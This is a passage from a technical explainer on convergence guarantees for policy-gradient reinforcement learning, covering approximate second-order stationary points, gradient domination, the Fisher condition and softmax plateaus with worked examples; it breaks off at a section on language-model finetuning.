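Bounding the third derivatives of J shows that ρ = ¼ is valid for this task, so the threshold is ε = 1/16. With ε = 0.01, the curvature tolerance is 0.05 and the test correctly rejects the saddle. With ε = 0.1, the tolerance is 0.158 and the coin-tossing policy counts as an approximate second-order stationary point.

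At ε = 1/16, the length √(ε/ρ) is ½, and the bound derived above limits the gain within that distance to 0.052. The largest gain along the direction (1, 1) within the same distance is about 0.015. The policy could still nearly double its return, from ½ towards 1, but only by moving much further, and the definition does not rule that out.

Any upper bound ρ on how fast the Hessian changes is valid, but a larger ρ weakens the guarantee by making the curvature test easier to pass. With ρ at 8 million, the value from the formula of Sun and colleagues, an ε-SOSP guarantee excludes a saddle as steep as this one only if ε is below about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Tasks with long horizons may have much steeper saddles, or a true ρ far below the formula's value, but the theorem does not establish either.

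### How to read a convergence theorem

People who train policies usually keep the last one, or the one with the highest measured return, but many theorems concern a different point. The ascent argument, for instance, bounds only the smallest of K gradient norms. Jin and colleagues note that the last iterate may not be an ε-FOSP, and that one can find an iterate that is an ε-FOSP by computing the gradient norm at each.

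That works when gradients are exact. A policy's gradient has to be estimated, and the estimate's error must be below ε to show whether the policy is approximately first-order stationary. In the single decision between rewards of 11 and 10, one run's estimate without a baseline has a standard deviation of 5.25 at θ = 0, so reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 276,000 runs. Checking the curvature requires further estimates.

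The iterate with the smallest gradient can also be a bad policy. In the matching-task run that starts just off the line b = −a, the gradient norm grows about tenfold from the tenth update to the thirtieth, while J rises from 0.500 to 0.94. Choosing the iterate with the smallest gradient over these 30 updates would therefore keep the coin-tossing policy. Neither iterate is an ε-SOSP at ε = 0.01, because the tenth fails the curvature condition and the thirtieth fails the gradient condition.

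Other theorems, such as Zhang and colleagues' result for a constant step size, bound only the average squared gradient norm over the run. Such a bound does not guarantee a small gradient at any particular iterate, but it does bound the expected squared gradient norm at an iterate drawn uniformly at random from the run, because that expectation equals the average. For their second-order theorem, Zhang and colleagues use an algorithm that records the parameters at regular intervals and returns one of the recorded vectors at random. Mu and Klabjan prove that some iterate θ_T is an ε-SOSP and give an upper bound on T, but they do not show that later iterates remain ε-SOSPs.

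The number of updates needed to reach a given ε also depends on whether ε bounds the gradient norm or its square. In one of their first-order theorems, Zhang and colleagues use ε for the expected squared norm, so ε = 0.01 corresponds to a typical gradient norm of 0.1. The theorem requires on the order of 1/ε² updates under that convention, or 1/ε⁴ if ε bounds the norm itself.

A bound on the expected gradient norm limits the average over all possible runs, so an expected norm of 0.01 is compatible with a norm of zero in 99% of runs and 1 in the rest. A high-probability theorem guarantees that at least a fraction 1 − δ of runs meet the bound, but doesn't restrict the others. A bound in expectation implies a high-probability bound with a looser threshold. For example, if the expected squared norm is at most ε², Markov's inequality ensures that the norm is at most 4.5ε with probability at least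 95%.

A smaller failure probability δ requires more steps or trajectories, and how many more depends on the theorem. In Zhang and colleagues' second-order theorem, the bound on the number of steps is proportional to 1/δ, so reducing δ from 10% to 0.1% multiplies the bound by 100. In Sun and colleagues' theorem, δ appears inside a logarithm, so the same reduction typically less than doubles the number of trajectories in a gradient estimate.

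Finally, the number of updates can hide how much data an algorithm needs. Sun and colleagues' theorem requires 7,000 updates if ε = 0.01 and the constants that bound the return and its derivatives are all 1. But for a failure probability of 5%, each of the large gradient estimates that the algorithm makes at regular intervals uses more than four billion trajectories. The proof shows that these numbers are sufficient in the worst case, and nobody would run the algorithm this way. Zhang and colleagues count steps in their theorem and explain in a footnote how to convert them to interactions with the environment. Each step needs 1/(1 − γ) + 1/(1 − √γ) interactions on average, which is about 300 for γ = 0.99. Khorasani and colleagues count trajectories directly, which makes the amount of data easier to see.

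### The effect of scale

Approximate stationarity depends on the units of reward, but exact stationarity does not. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant leaves a zero gradient at zero and does not change the sign of any eigenvalue of the Hessian.

Multiplying every reward by c > 0 also multiplies the gradient, the Hessian and ρ by c. The two tests become c‖∇J‖ ≤ ε and cλmax ≤ √(cρε), which is the same as requiring an (ε/c)-SOSP of the original J. If agreement in the matching task earns 0.01 instead of 1, the smallest ε at which the saddle passes falls from 1/16 to 1/1,600. The coin-tossing policy then passes at ε = 0.01, where it failed before, although the task and its best policies have not changed.

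Changing the scale of the parameters has a similar effect. If we write θ = sφ and train φ instead, the gradient is multiplied by s, the Hessian by s² and ρ by s³. An ε-SOSP in the new parameters is therefore an (ε/s)-SOSP in the old ones. The coupled definition has a practical advantage because both kinds of rescaling are equivalent to changing ε. With separate tolerances, the change of parameters divides ε_g by s but ε_h by s², which changes how strict the two tests are relative to each other.

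No such conversion exists when the parameters have different scales. In the matching task, substituting a = 10a′ and b = b′/10 leaves the saddle's λmax at 1/8, because the factors cancel in the mixed second derivative. But the third derivative with respect to a′ is up to 1,000 times as large as the one with respect to a, and any valid ρ must now be at least 125. The saddle then passes the curvature test from ε = 1/8,000 upward, whereas the threshold in the old parameters was 1/16. A value of ε therefore means little for a neural network unless the parametrisation is also given, because weights in different layers can have very different effects on the actions.

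### What ε does not measure

A small ε does not guarantee that a policy is close to a stationary point or to the best return. For example, on a peak of the form J = J* − ½κx², which has downward curvature κ, the gradient norm is κ|x|. It equals ε at a distance of ε/κ from the top, where the return is ε²/(2κ) below J*. With ε = 0.01, the distance is 0.01 and the shortfall is 0.00005 if κ = 1, but the distance is 100 and the shortfall is 0.5 if κ = 0.0001.

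An approximate stationary point can exist where there is no exact one, as in the single decision between rewards of 11 and 10. The slope is about 0.000045 at both θ = 10 and θ = −10, but the policy at θ = 10 is almost optimal, while the policy at θ = −10 almost always picks the worse action.

A small ε guarantees that a point is close to a local maximum only under an assumption about the whole landscape. Chen and colleagues describe one such assumption, a quantitative strict-saddle condition. Restated for maximisation, it requires every point outside the neighbourhoods of local maxima to have a gradient norm or an upward curvature above some fixed positive level. An approximate SOSP with a small enough ε must then lie near a local maximum. The matching task does not meet this condition, because it has no local maximum at any finite point and its gradient and curvature both approach zero as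 a and b grow.

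## Which policy problems have bad stationary points?

In some policy problems, a small gradient proves that a policy is good. Paczolay and colleagues call convergence to a local optimum the best one can hope for "in full generality", but many problems allow stronger guarantees. Whether a problem has bad stationary points depends on where the runs start, what the agent can observe and which policies its parameters can express.

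### Gradient domination

J is gradient dominated if there is a constant c such that, at every θ,

J* − J(θ) ≤ c‖∇J(θ)‖

where J* is the highest possible return. The left-hand side is the policy's shortfall. At a stationary point the right-hand side is zero, so the shortfall is zero too. Such a J has no saddles, no minima and no poor local maxima, and an ε-FOSP falls short of the best return by at most cε. A stronger version has the squared gradient norm on the right. With c = 10 and a gradient norm of 0.01, the first version allows a shortfall of 0.1 and the squared version only 0.001.

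A gradient-dominated J need not be concave. It may curve upward in places, provided that it is steep wherever it is low.

Gradient domination also turns the ascent argument into a statement about returns. Let Dₖ be the shortfall after k exact updates with step size 1/L. Each update reduces it by at least ‖∇J‖²/(2L), and the first version of the inequality makes ‖∇J‖ at least Dₖ/c. So

Dₖ₊₁ ≤ Dₖ − Dₖ²/(2Lc²), which implies Dₖ ≤ 2Lc²/k

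Under the squared version, each update removes at least a fraction 1/(2Lc) of the remaining shortfall, so the shortfall shrinks geometrically.

### One free probability per state and action

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved an inequality of this kind for problems with finitely many states and actions, where the parameters are the action probabilities π(a | s) themselves. Since the gradient need not vanish at a maximum when parameters have limits, the proof uses a different measure of stationarity, the largest first-order gain from moving towards any other policy π̄:

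G(π) = max over π̄ of (π̄ − π)·∇J(π)

At the maximum of J = p, for example, G is zero. The inequality is

J* − J(π) ≤ C·G(π), with C = maxₛ d*(s)/dπ(s)

Here dπ(s) is again the expected discounted number of visits to state s, and d*(s) is the same quantity under an optimal policy.

To prove the inequality, let the advantage A(s, a) be the gain from taking action a in state s and then following π, compared with following π from s. By the performance difference lemma, the shortfall of π is the total advantage an optimal policy would collect along its own path, which is at most Σₛ d*(s)·maxₐ A(s, a). The gradient contains the same advantages but weights them by how often the current policy visits each state, so G(π) = Σₛ dπ(s)·maxₐ A(s, a). No term in either sum is negative, because the best action in a state is never worse than the policy's average there. Replacing d*(s) with C·dπ(s), which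 is at least as large, therefore gives the inequality.

C is finite only if the current policy visits every state that the optimal policy visits. Every run visits its starting state, so dπ(s) is at least μ(s), the probability that a run starts in s. If μ is positive at every state the optimal policy visits, C is at most maxₛ d*(s)/μ(s) for every policy, and no bad stationary point exists.

The resulting guarantee can still be weak in practice. For gradient ascent that moves each update back to the nearest valid probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues' upper bound on the number of updates grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁶ and with the square of the mismatch between d* and μ. With ten states, four actions, γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1 and uniformly random starts, the bound is about 2 × 10¹³ updates for a shortfall of 0.1. This bound covers the worst case and assumes exact gradients.

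### Why the starting states matter

In the two-step task with J = pq, the worst policy is stationary because coverage is missing. The agent reaches a second state with probability p and acts correctly there with probability q. The slope with respect to p is q and the slope with respect to q is p, because the agent is rewarded only if it both reaches the second state and acts correctly there. At p = q = 0 the return is the lowest possible, yet both slopes are zero. Raising either probability alone leaves the return at 0, but raising both to 0.1 lifts it to 0.01.

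An optimal policy visits the second state once per run and the current policy visits it p times on average, so C = 1/p. With p = q = 0.01, G is 0.0198 and C is 100, so the inequality allows a shortfall of up to 1.98. The true shortfall is 0.9999.

Now suppose that half of the training runs start in the second state. The training objective becomes ½pq + ½q. Its slope with respect to q is ½(1 + p), which is at least ½ for every policy, so ascent raises q to 1 and then p to 1. C is now at most 2, and the resulting policy is also optimal for runs that start in the first state. Runs can often start in any state in a simulator, but usually not on a physical robot.

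In the pq task, a second-order test would have found a direction of increase, since J curves upward along (1, 1). Poor state coverage can also create true local maxima. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, describe a row of states in which every run starts at the left end. The reward each period is −1 at the left end, −2 in between and 0 at the right end. If the horizon is long enough, the best policy always moves right. But if the agent always moves left, slightly raising its chance of stepping right at the start only makes it more likely to enter a state with a lower reward, from which it soon returns. Always moving left is therefore a local maximum of the return, even though the agent observes the state and can set its probability of moving right separately in each one.

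### Linear-quadratic control

Gradient domination also holds in a classic control problem with continuous states. The state is a vector xₜ that evolves as xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ, where uₜ is the control, and each step costs xₜᵀMxₜ + uₜᵀNuₜ for fixed positive definite matrices M and N. The controller sees the whole state and applies uₜ = −Kxₜ, so the matrix K contains the policy parameters. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that every K with finite cost satisfies

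cost(K) − cost(K*) ≤ ‖S*‖/(s²n) · ‖∇cost(K)‖²

provided that s is positive. S is the expected sum of xₜxₜᵀ over a run, which records how far the system travels in each direction. S* is its value under the optimal controller K*, s is the smallest eigenvalue of S under K, and n is the smallest eigenvalue of N. This is the squared version of gradient domination, stated for a cost.

The starting states again determine whether the constant is finite. If they vary in every direction, s has a positive lower bound that holds for all K, and every stationary point is optimal. If the system never moves in some direction, s is zero and the gradient contains no information about how K acts there, as with the unvisited second state of the pq task.

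A one-dimensional case shows the shape of the cost. Let xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ with a start at 1 or −1, a cost of x² + u² per step and u = −kx. Summing the series gives

cost(k) = (1 + k²)/(2k − k²) for 0 < k < 2

Outside this range the state never dies away and the cost is infinite. The only stationary point is k ≈ 0.618, with a cost of about 1.618. At k = 1 the cost is 2 and the slope is 2. The inequality then gives an upper bound of 4.7 on the excess cost, while the true excess is 0.38.

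The cost has no finite L over the whole range. At k = 0.01 the slope is about −5,000, so a gradient step with step size 0.001 would move k to about 5, far outside the stable range. Fazel and colleagues point out that standard results on gradient descent and on escaping saddles therefore do not apply directly. They prove convergence by showing that small enough steps from a stable controller keep the system stable. With three or more state variables the cost need not be convex, and they give an example of two controllers with finite costs whose average has infinite cost.

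### Restricted policies and hidden state

Bhandari and Russo point out that finite tables of probabilities and linear controllers are both closed under policy improvement, the operation that chooses, in every state, the action with the highest Q-value under the current policy. A policy class is closed if this operation never produces a policy outside the class. For example, improving a linear controller gives another linear controller. Threshold rules for when to accept an offer are also closed.

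Their main theorem shows that every stationary point is globally optimal if the class is closed, the starting states cover those the optimal policy visits, and a one-step problem has no bad stationary points. The one-step problem holds the current visits dθ(s) and values Qθ(s, a) fixed and maximises Σₛ dθ(s) Σₐ π(a | s)Qθ(s, a) over the action probabilities π(a | s). By the policy gradient theorem, this problem and J have the same gradient at the current policy. A stationary point of J is therefore also stationary in the one-step problem, and so optimal there within the class. Closure then implies that no switch of action in any visited state would help, even one that gives a policy outside the class. Given coverage, a policy that no such switch can improve is optimal.

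It is not enough for the class to contain an optimal policy, as Bhandari and Russo show with a two-state counterexample. Staying in the left state costs 1 per period, staying in the right state costs nothing, and moving between them costs 2. The agent must choose "right" with the same probability θ in both states. Take γ = 0.9 and let half the runs start in each state. Solving for the expected total gives

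J(θ) = −10.5 − 17.5θ + 27θ²

The best policy is θ = 1, where J = −1. As θ increases from 0, J falls from −10.5 to about −13.3 at θ ≈ 0.32, then rises. Gradient ascent from θ = 0.3 therefore ends at θ = 0, a local maximum where J is 9.5 below its best value. The slope there is −17.5, so using curvature information would not help it escape.

Giving each state its own probability would remove the trap. For an agent that always goes left, staying in the right state for one more period costs 9.9 in total, against 11 for leaving, so policy improvement makes it stay. Once it always stays there, moving right from the left state costs 2 in total, against 10 for remaining on the left, so the next improvement makes it move. The shared θ blocks the first change, because raising θ would also make the agent leave the left state too early.

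Bhandari and Russo also bound the shortfall when a policy class is only approximately closed. The bound multiplies the one-step gain that the class cannot express by a coverage constant and by 1/(1 − γ). At θ = 0 in this example, the agent visits the right state an average of 0.5 times per run and would gain 1.1 by staying there, so the class misses a gain of 0.55. The coverage constant is at most 1.9 and 1/(1 − γ) is 10, which gives a bound of 10.45, close to the true shortfall of 9.5. A small defect in the policy class can therefore cause a large shortfall when the horizon is long.

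An agent that cannot see its state faces the same restriction, since it has to behave alike in situations that call for different actions. The saddle in the matching task arises this way. Suppose instead that the second choice sees the first and has its own parameter for each case. It picks option 1 with probability q₁ = σ(b₁) after option 1, and with probability q₂ = σ(b₂) after option 2. The return becomes

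J = pq₁ + (1 − p)(1 − q₂)

At the uniform policy, the slopes with respect to a, b₁ and b₂ are 0, 1/8 and −1/8, so the policy is no longer stationary. The slope with respect to b₁ is positive at every finite setting, so the task has no stationary point. The blind version forces b₁ = b₂ = b, so its slope with respect to b is the sum of the slopes for b₁ and b₂, which cancel at the uniform policy.

For tasks with a fixed number of steps and separate parameters for each step, Bhandari and Russo require only that the policy class contain an optimal policy and that the starting states and the one-step problem meet certain conditions. Base-stock rules, which reorder goods up to a target level in each period, meet these requirements. The blind matching task falls outside the theorem, even though it has separate parameters for its two steps and its return can approach 1. The theorem uses "optimal"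 to mean optimal from every state, and a blind second choice cannot match both possible first choices. Hidden state causes a similar problem in linear control. *On the Gradient Domination of the LQG Problem* (2025) cites earlier work on the lack of gradient domination when state information is incomplete.

### The Fisher condition

Neural network policies are rarely closed under policy improvement in any way that one could check. Another group of results replaces closure with a condition on the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the parameters affect the agent's behaviour:

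F(θ) = Σₛ dθ(s) Σₐ πθ(a | s) ∇log πθ(a | s) ∇log πθ(a | s)ᵀ

For a unit vector v, vᵀFv is the expected discounted sum of squared rates at which the log-probabilities of the agent's actions change as θ moves along v. The condition requires every eigenvalue of F to be at least some m > 0, for all θ. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) explains the condition as the absence of redundant or "flat" directions, so any change in the parameters changes the policy's behaviour.

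Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *An Improved Analysis of (Variance-Reduced) Policy Gradient and Natural Policy Gradient Methods*, showed that with a positive definite Fisher matrix, a policy gradient method previously known only to reach stationary points reaches the globally optimal value, up to an approximation error. The reason is an inequality of the form

J* − J(θ) ≤ B/((1 − γ)m) · ‖∇J(θ)‖ + e

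where B bounds the length of ∇log πθ and e is the approximation error. (Papers usually average F over the steps of a run instead of summing it, which absorbs the factor 1/(1 − γ) into m.)

The derivation of the bound starts with a least-squares fit of the advantages A(s, a) by a linear function u·∇log πθ(a | s), over the states and actions of the current policy. The best fit is u = F⁻¹∇J, so its length is at most ‖∇J‖/m. By the performance difference lemma, the shortfall is the total advantage along the optimal policy's path. Each advantage is its fitted value plus a remainder. The fitted values add up to at most B‖u‖/(1 − γ), which gives the first term of the bound, and the remainders add up to e.

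The error e measures how badly the policy's log-probability gradients reproduce the advantages in the states an optimal policy would visit. *Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient with Hessian-aided Momentum Variance Reduction* (2024) includes such a term because policies that meet the Fisher condition may not include all stochastic policies. *Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods* (2023) also derives sample bounds for policies that meet this condition.

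Papers differ in which policy they use to measure the error. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* uses the current policy and reports that Ding and colleagues use the optimal policy. Error under the current policy is easier to estimate from data. But the derivation needs a good fit along the optimal path, and a small average error under the current policy does not ensure a good fit in states that policy rarely visits, so an assumption about coverage is also needed.

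### What a second-order guarantee adds

Zhang and colleagues assume a positive definite Fisher matrix and rewards that are all positive or all negative to prove that their algorithm escapes saddles and reaches approximate second-order stationary points. But the Fisher condition, with a uniform lower bound m, already limits how bad any stationary point can be. If e is 0.05 and the best return is 1, every exact stationary point has a return of at least 0.95, whether it is a maximum or a saddle, so escaping a saddle could gain at most 0.05.

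The small tasks show what happens when e is large or m is tiny. In the table, e is the exact sum of the remainders along the best policy's path.

| Policy | Shortfall | Gradient norm | Smallest eigenvalue of F | e | Is it an ε-SOSP at ε = 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, blind, two fair coins | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | no |
| Matching, second choice sees the first, all fair coins | 0.5 | 0.177 | 0.125 | 0 | no |
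| Aiming, poor peak at θ ≈ 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | yes |
| Choice between 11 and 10, θ = −10 | 1.00 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0 | yes |

The blind coin-tosser comfortably satisfies the Fisher condition at the saddle. Its second action has an advantage of +½ if it matches the first and −½ if it does not, but the gradient of its log-probability depends only on which option it picks. The best fit to the advantage is therefore zero, and e equals the entire shortfall. A second-order guarantee is useful here because it rules out a policy that the first-order bound allows. If the policy can observe its first choice when making the second, the fit is perfect, so e = 0 and the gradient cannot vanish at a bad policy.

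In the aiming task, F equals 1 at every θ, so the Fisher condition holds everywhere, but J has a poor local maximum. The linear fit is zero at that maximum and gives no indication of the higher peak. A second-order guarantee doesn't help, because the policy there satisfies both the first- and second-order conditions.

So the second-order guarantee matters most when e is large and the bad stationary points are saddles. When e is small, the guarantee adds little assurance of quality, though using curvature can still reduce the number of samples needed. *Stochastic Second-Order Methods Improve Best-Known Sample Complexity of SGD* (Masiha, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2022) assumes the inequality J* − J ≤ τ‖∇J‖ + e for some constant τ and notes that the Fisher condition with a bounded approximation error implies it. When e = 0, the paper's curvature-based method needs on the order of 1/ε^2.5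 samples to come within ε of the best return, compared with 1/ε³ for the best earlier bound on plain stochastic policy gradient.

A small e is also of little use if m is small. With B = 1, γ = 0.99 and m = 1, the factor in front of the gradient norm is 100, so a gradient norm of 0.01 allows a shortfall of 1 even when e is zero. The first-order bound cannot rule out an improvement at such a policy, and the curvature may still reveal one.

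### Where the Fisher condition fails

The last row of the table fails because no positive m is a lower bound on F for all θ. For a logistic choice, F = σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)), which is 0.25 at θ = 0, 0.0066 at θ = ±5 and 0.000045 at θ = ±10. The fit is perfect in this task, but at θ = ±10 F⁻¹ multiplies the tiny gradient by about 22,000, so the bound does not rule out the policy that almost always picks the worse action. Training usually pushes a softmax policy towards near-certain choices, so the condition fails where successful runs end up.

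Many policies violate the condition at every parameter setting. If a softmax policy has a separate score for each action, adding the same number to every score in a state changes no probability, so F has a zero eigenvalue. Fixing one score per state removes this redundancy. Networks of rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, are also redundant, because doubling all the weights into a unit, including its bias, and halving the weights out of it leaves the policy unchanged. Parameters that affect only states the agent never visits also contribute zeros to F, so the condition also requires coverage by the current policy.

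Gaussian policies are a better case. If the action has mean φ(s)ᵀθ and fixed variance v, where φ(s) is the state's feature vector, then F is the visit-weighted sum of φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ divided by v. F stays bounded below as long as the features of the states each policy visits cover every direction in feature space. But the aiming policy belongs to this family, so a lower bound on F does not by itself make the landscape benign.

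For softmax policies with one score per state and action, Agarwal and colleagues proved that exact gradient ascent approaches the global maximum if the starting distribution covers every state and the step size is small enough, though it can be very slow. They also showed that a finite guarantee can be restored by adding a log barrier to J, a penalty that grows without limit as any action probability approaches zero. If the gradient of the penalised objective is small enough relative to the penalty weight λ, every action that would improve the policy must have at least half the probability it would have under a uniform policy. The gradient therefore cannot be small merely because a good action has a tiny probability, and the shortfall from the global maximum is at most 2λ/(1 − γ) times the mismatch between the optimal policy's visits and the starting distribution.

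In the choice between rewards of 11 and 10 with λ = 0.1, the penalised slope at θ = −10 is 0.05, about 1,100 times the original slope. Gradient ascent now converges to a probability of 0.95 for the better action. The shortfall is 0.05, within the theorem's bound of 0.2.

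## Can a bad policy pass both tests?

A second-order guarantee with a small enough ε excludes the coin-tossing policy, because that policy is at a saddle point where J curves upward in some direction. A bad policy on a plateau can still pass both tests, because J is nearly flat there and the gradient and upward curvature can both be tiny, even with no stationary point or good policy nearby.

### One choice

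Suppose the rewards in the earlier example are 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one, instead of 11 and 10, so that J(θ) = σ(θ). At θ = −10, the return, slope and curvature are all about 0.000045, because σ(θ) is close to e^θ when θ is very negative, and e^θ is its own derivative. The higher derivatives are about the same size.

The Hessian constant ρ = 1/8 is valid for this task, so at ε = 0.0001 a policy passes the tests if its slope is at most 0.0001 and its curvature is at most 0.0035. The policy at θ = −10 passes both and is therefore an ε-SOSP, even though it picks the wrong action more than 99.99% of the time and J has no finite stationary point.

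A smaller ε would exclude this policy but not others with a more negative θ. At θ = −20, for example, the slope is 2 × 10⁻⁹. However small ε is, some policy with a return close to zero passes both tests.

Gradient ascent eventually leaves the plateau. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, it takes about 22,000 updates to get from θ = −10 to θ = 0, where the return is ½. From θ = −20, it takes about 485 million.

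### Twenty choices in a row

A plateau can also arise when no choice is close to certain. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for making 20 right choices in a row, and any wrong choice ends the run with no reward. Each choice has its own logistic parameter and is currently right with probability p = ¼.

- The return is J = (¼)²⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹³.
- Each partial derivative is (1 − p)J = 0.75J, so the gradient norm is √20 · 0.75J ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹².
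- The Hessian has (1 − p)(1 − 2p)J = 0.375J on its diagonal and (1 − p)²J = 0.5625J everywhere else. The strongest upward curvature is in the direction that changes all 20 parameters equally, where λmax = 0.375J + 19 · 0.5625J ≈ 10⁻¹¹.

This policy passes both tests for any ε above about 3 × 10⁻¹², while the best possible return is 1. Exact gradient ascent with a step size of 1 would need about 100 billion updates to reach a return of ½.

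If the parameters are the probabilities themselves, the worst policy can pass both exact tests with only three steps. With two steps, J = pq has upward curvature at p = q = 0, so the worst policy fails the second-order test. With three, J = pqr has a zero gradient and a zero Hessian at p = q = r = 0, and its first nonzero derivative is third-order. With 20 steps, all derivatives below the twentieth order are zero at the worst policy.

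Agarwal and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for a chain of H + 2 states with a reward only at the far end. In each state, one of four actions leads towards the reward. The parameters are the action probabilities and γ = H/(H + 1). Suppose that all parameters lie strictly between 0 and 1, and that the action leading to the reward has probability below ¼ in every state. Then for every order

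k ≤ H/(40 log(2H)) − 1

the k-th derivative of J has norm at most (1/3)^(H/4). The policy nevertheless falls short of the best return by at least (H + 1)/8 − (H + 1)²/3^H.

The condition on k excludes short chains. With natural logarithms, the theorem applies to the gradient only when H ≥ 562 and to the Hessian only when H ≥ 900. At H = 900, it bounds both by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁸, and the shortfall is at least 112. The theorem does not apply at H = 20, so a short task needs a direct calculation like the one above.

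Agarwal and colleagues conclude that results on escaping saddles do not directly imply global convergence. They also point out that methods that deliberately seek out unfamiliar states solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially. The difficulty is specific to methods that search for a policy with a small gradient.

### Why softmax policies flatten out

The plateau at θ = −10 is an instance of a general property of softmax policies. With one score θ(s, a) for each state and action, the gradient is

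∂J/∂θ(s, a) = dθ(s) · π(a | s) · A(s, a)

where dθ(s) again counts the discounted visits to state s, and A(s, a) is the advantage of action a there.

When the policy is almost deterministic in some state, every entry of the gradient for that state is close to zero, whether the favoured action is the best or the worst. The actions the policy rarely takes have π(a | s) close to zero, so their derivatives are close to zero even if their advantages are large. The favoured action has π(a | s) close to 1, but its advantage is close to zero because the policy's average value in that state is almost equal to the value of that action.

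The curvature vanishes for a related reason. If an action has probability π, the derivative of π with respect to that action's own score is π(1 − π), and with respect to another action's score it is minus the product of the two actions' probabilities. These derivatives and their own derivatives all tend to zero as the policy becomes deterministic. With ten states and four actions there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 deterministic policies. Around each of them is a region of parameters where the policy passes both tests, and usually only a few of these deterministic policies are optimal.

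The first factor, dθ(s), also causes plateaus. In the 20-choice task, the agent reaches the last choice about once in 275 billion runs, so the slope for that choice is tiny even though getting it right is worth a full point.

### Guaranteed convergence and exponential time

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, added a rate to the proof by Agarwal and colleagues that exact softmax gradient ascent eventually reaches the best policy. For a single state with rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 2/5, the shortfall after k updates is at most

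5/(c²k)

where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point during training. The proof uses a form of gradient domination in which the constant varies with the policy: the gradient norm is at least π(a*) times the shortfall, where a* is the best action. On a plateau π(a*) is tiny, so a small gradient is compatible with a large shortfall.

A three-action example shows how much c matters. The rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, ascent comes close to the best policy within 100 updates. If the best action starts at 0.01 and the second-best at 0.05 instead, it takes more than 7,000. The two actions have similar advantages in this second run, but the gradient multiplies each advantage by the action's probability, so the score of the second-best action initially rises 4.4 times as fast. The policy moves towards choosing that action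 almost every time, and then has to leave the plateau around it.

With K actions and a uniform initial policy, c is at least 1/K in the single-state problem, and the bound becomes 5K²/k. For three actions, the shortfall is at most 0.01 after 4,500 updates.

A uniform start gives no such protection when there are many states. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed tasks with at most three actions per state on which softmax gradient ascent needs at least

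(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

updates to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07. Here |S| is the number of states, η is the step size, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The theorem assumes exact gradients, a uniform initial policy and uniformly random starting states. It requires γ above 0.96, η below (1 − γ)²/5, and |S| at least a constant times 1/(1 − γ)⁶.

The tasks contain a chain of key states, each of which needs at least about the 1.5th power of the time needed by the state two places earlier. Ignoring constant factors, if one state needs 1,000 updates, the state two places later needs about 32,000, the state four places later 5.6 million, and the state six places later 13 billion. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) explains that softmax ascent becomes slow when the best action's probability is close to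 zero.

These results are consistent. For a fixed task, Mei and colleagues' c is a positive constant, and the shortfall falls in proportion to 1/k. Across the tasks that Li and colleagues constructed, c can shrink extremely fast as the number of states and the horizon grow, so the bound, which contains 1/c², can become extremely large. The ascent argument also applies to these runs, which are so long that some policies along the way must have extremely small gradients while their average shortfall is still above 0.07.

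The softmax parameterisation causes the delay. Poor coverage does not explain it, since the runs start in every state with equal probability. If the parameters were the action probabilities themselves, Agarwal and colleagues' bound for projected gradient ascent would be polynomial on the same tasks.

### Entropy bonuses and natural gradients

A common remedy adds an entropy bonus to J, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random. Mei and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients, the shortfall in this modified objective shrinks exponentially with the number of updates. But the rate depends on the smallest action probability reached during training, so progress can still be slow from a bad initial policy. The bonus also changes the best policy. In the one-choice task with a bonus of weight w, the optimal probability of the right action is σ(1/w), which is 0.99995 for w = 0.1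 but only 0.73 for w = 1.

Switching the bonus off after a first phase removes this bias. However, Mei and colleagues' bound on the length of that phase grows like e^(1/w) and depends on the gap between the best and second-best rewards, which is not given to the agent.

The natural policy gradient multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix. For a softmax policy with one score per state and action, this cancels the factors dθ(s) and π(a | s), so each score moves in proportion to the advantage alone. Agarwal and colleagues proved that with exact gradients the method comes within ε of the best return in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, regardless of the number of states. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 200,000 updates.

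The one-choice task allows a direct comparison, starting from θ = −10 with a step size of 1. Agarwal and colleagues used the log barrier, a penalty on small probabilities, to restore a finite guarantee.

| Method | Size of the first update | Updates until the right action has probability ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.000045 | about 22,000 |
| Entropy bonus, weight 0.1 | 0.000091 | about 12,000 |
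| Log barrier, weight 0.1 | 0.05 | about 150 |
| Natural gradient | 1 | 10 |

The entropy bonus helps so little because entropy, unlike the log barrier, is bounded, and its slope also vanishes as the policy becomes deterministic.

In the 20-choice task, the natural gradient improves the last choice first and then works backwards. With small steps, the step sizes must add up to about 28 for the return to reach ½, compared with about 100 billion for the plain gradient. These figures assume exact gradients. An agent that estimates its gradients from runs would need about 1.1 trillion runs, on average, to see one success. Until then every reward is zero, so the estimated gradient is zero, and it stays zero when the natural gradient method multiplies it by a matrix.

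### Plateaus in language-model training

Language models are softmax policies over tokens, the pieces of text they produce one at a time. In reinforcement learning, the prompt is the starting state, and a checking program or a learned reward model usually assigns a single reward to the complete answer. A typical language model is far from deterministic, but it can assign nearly all its probability to answers with about the same reward.

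Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the gradient is small in this case. For one prompt,

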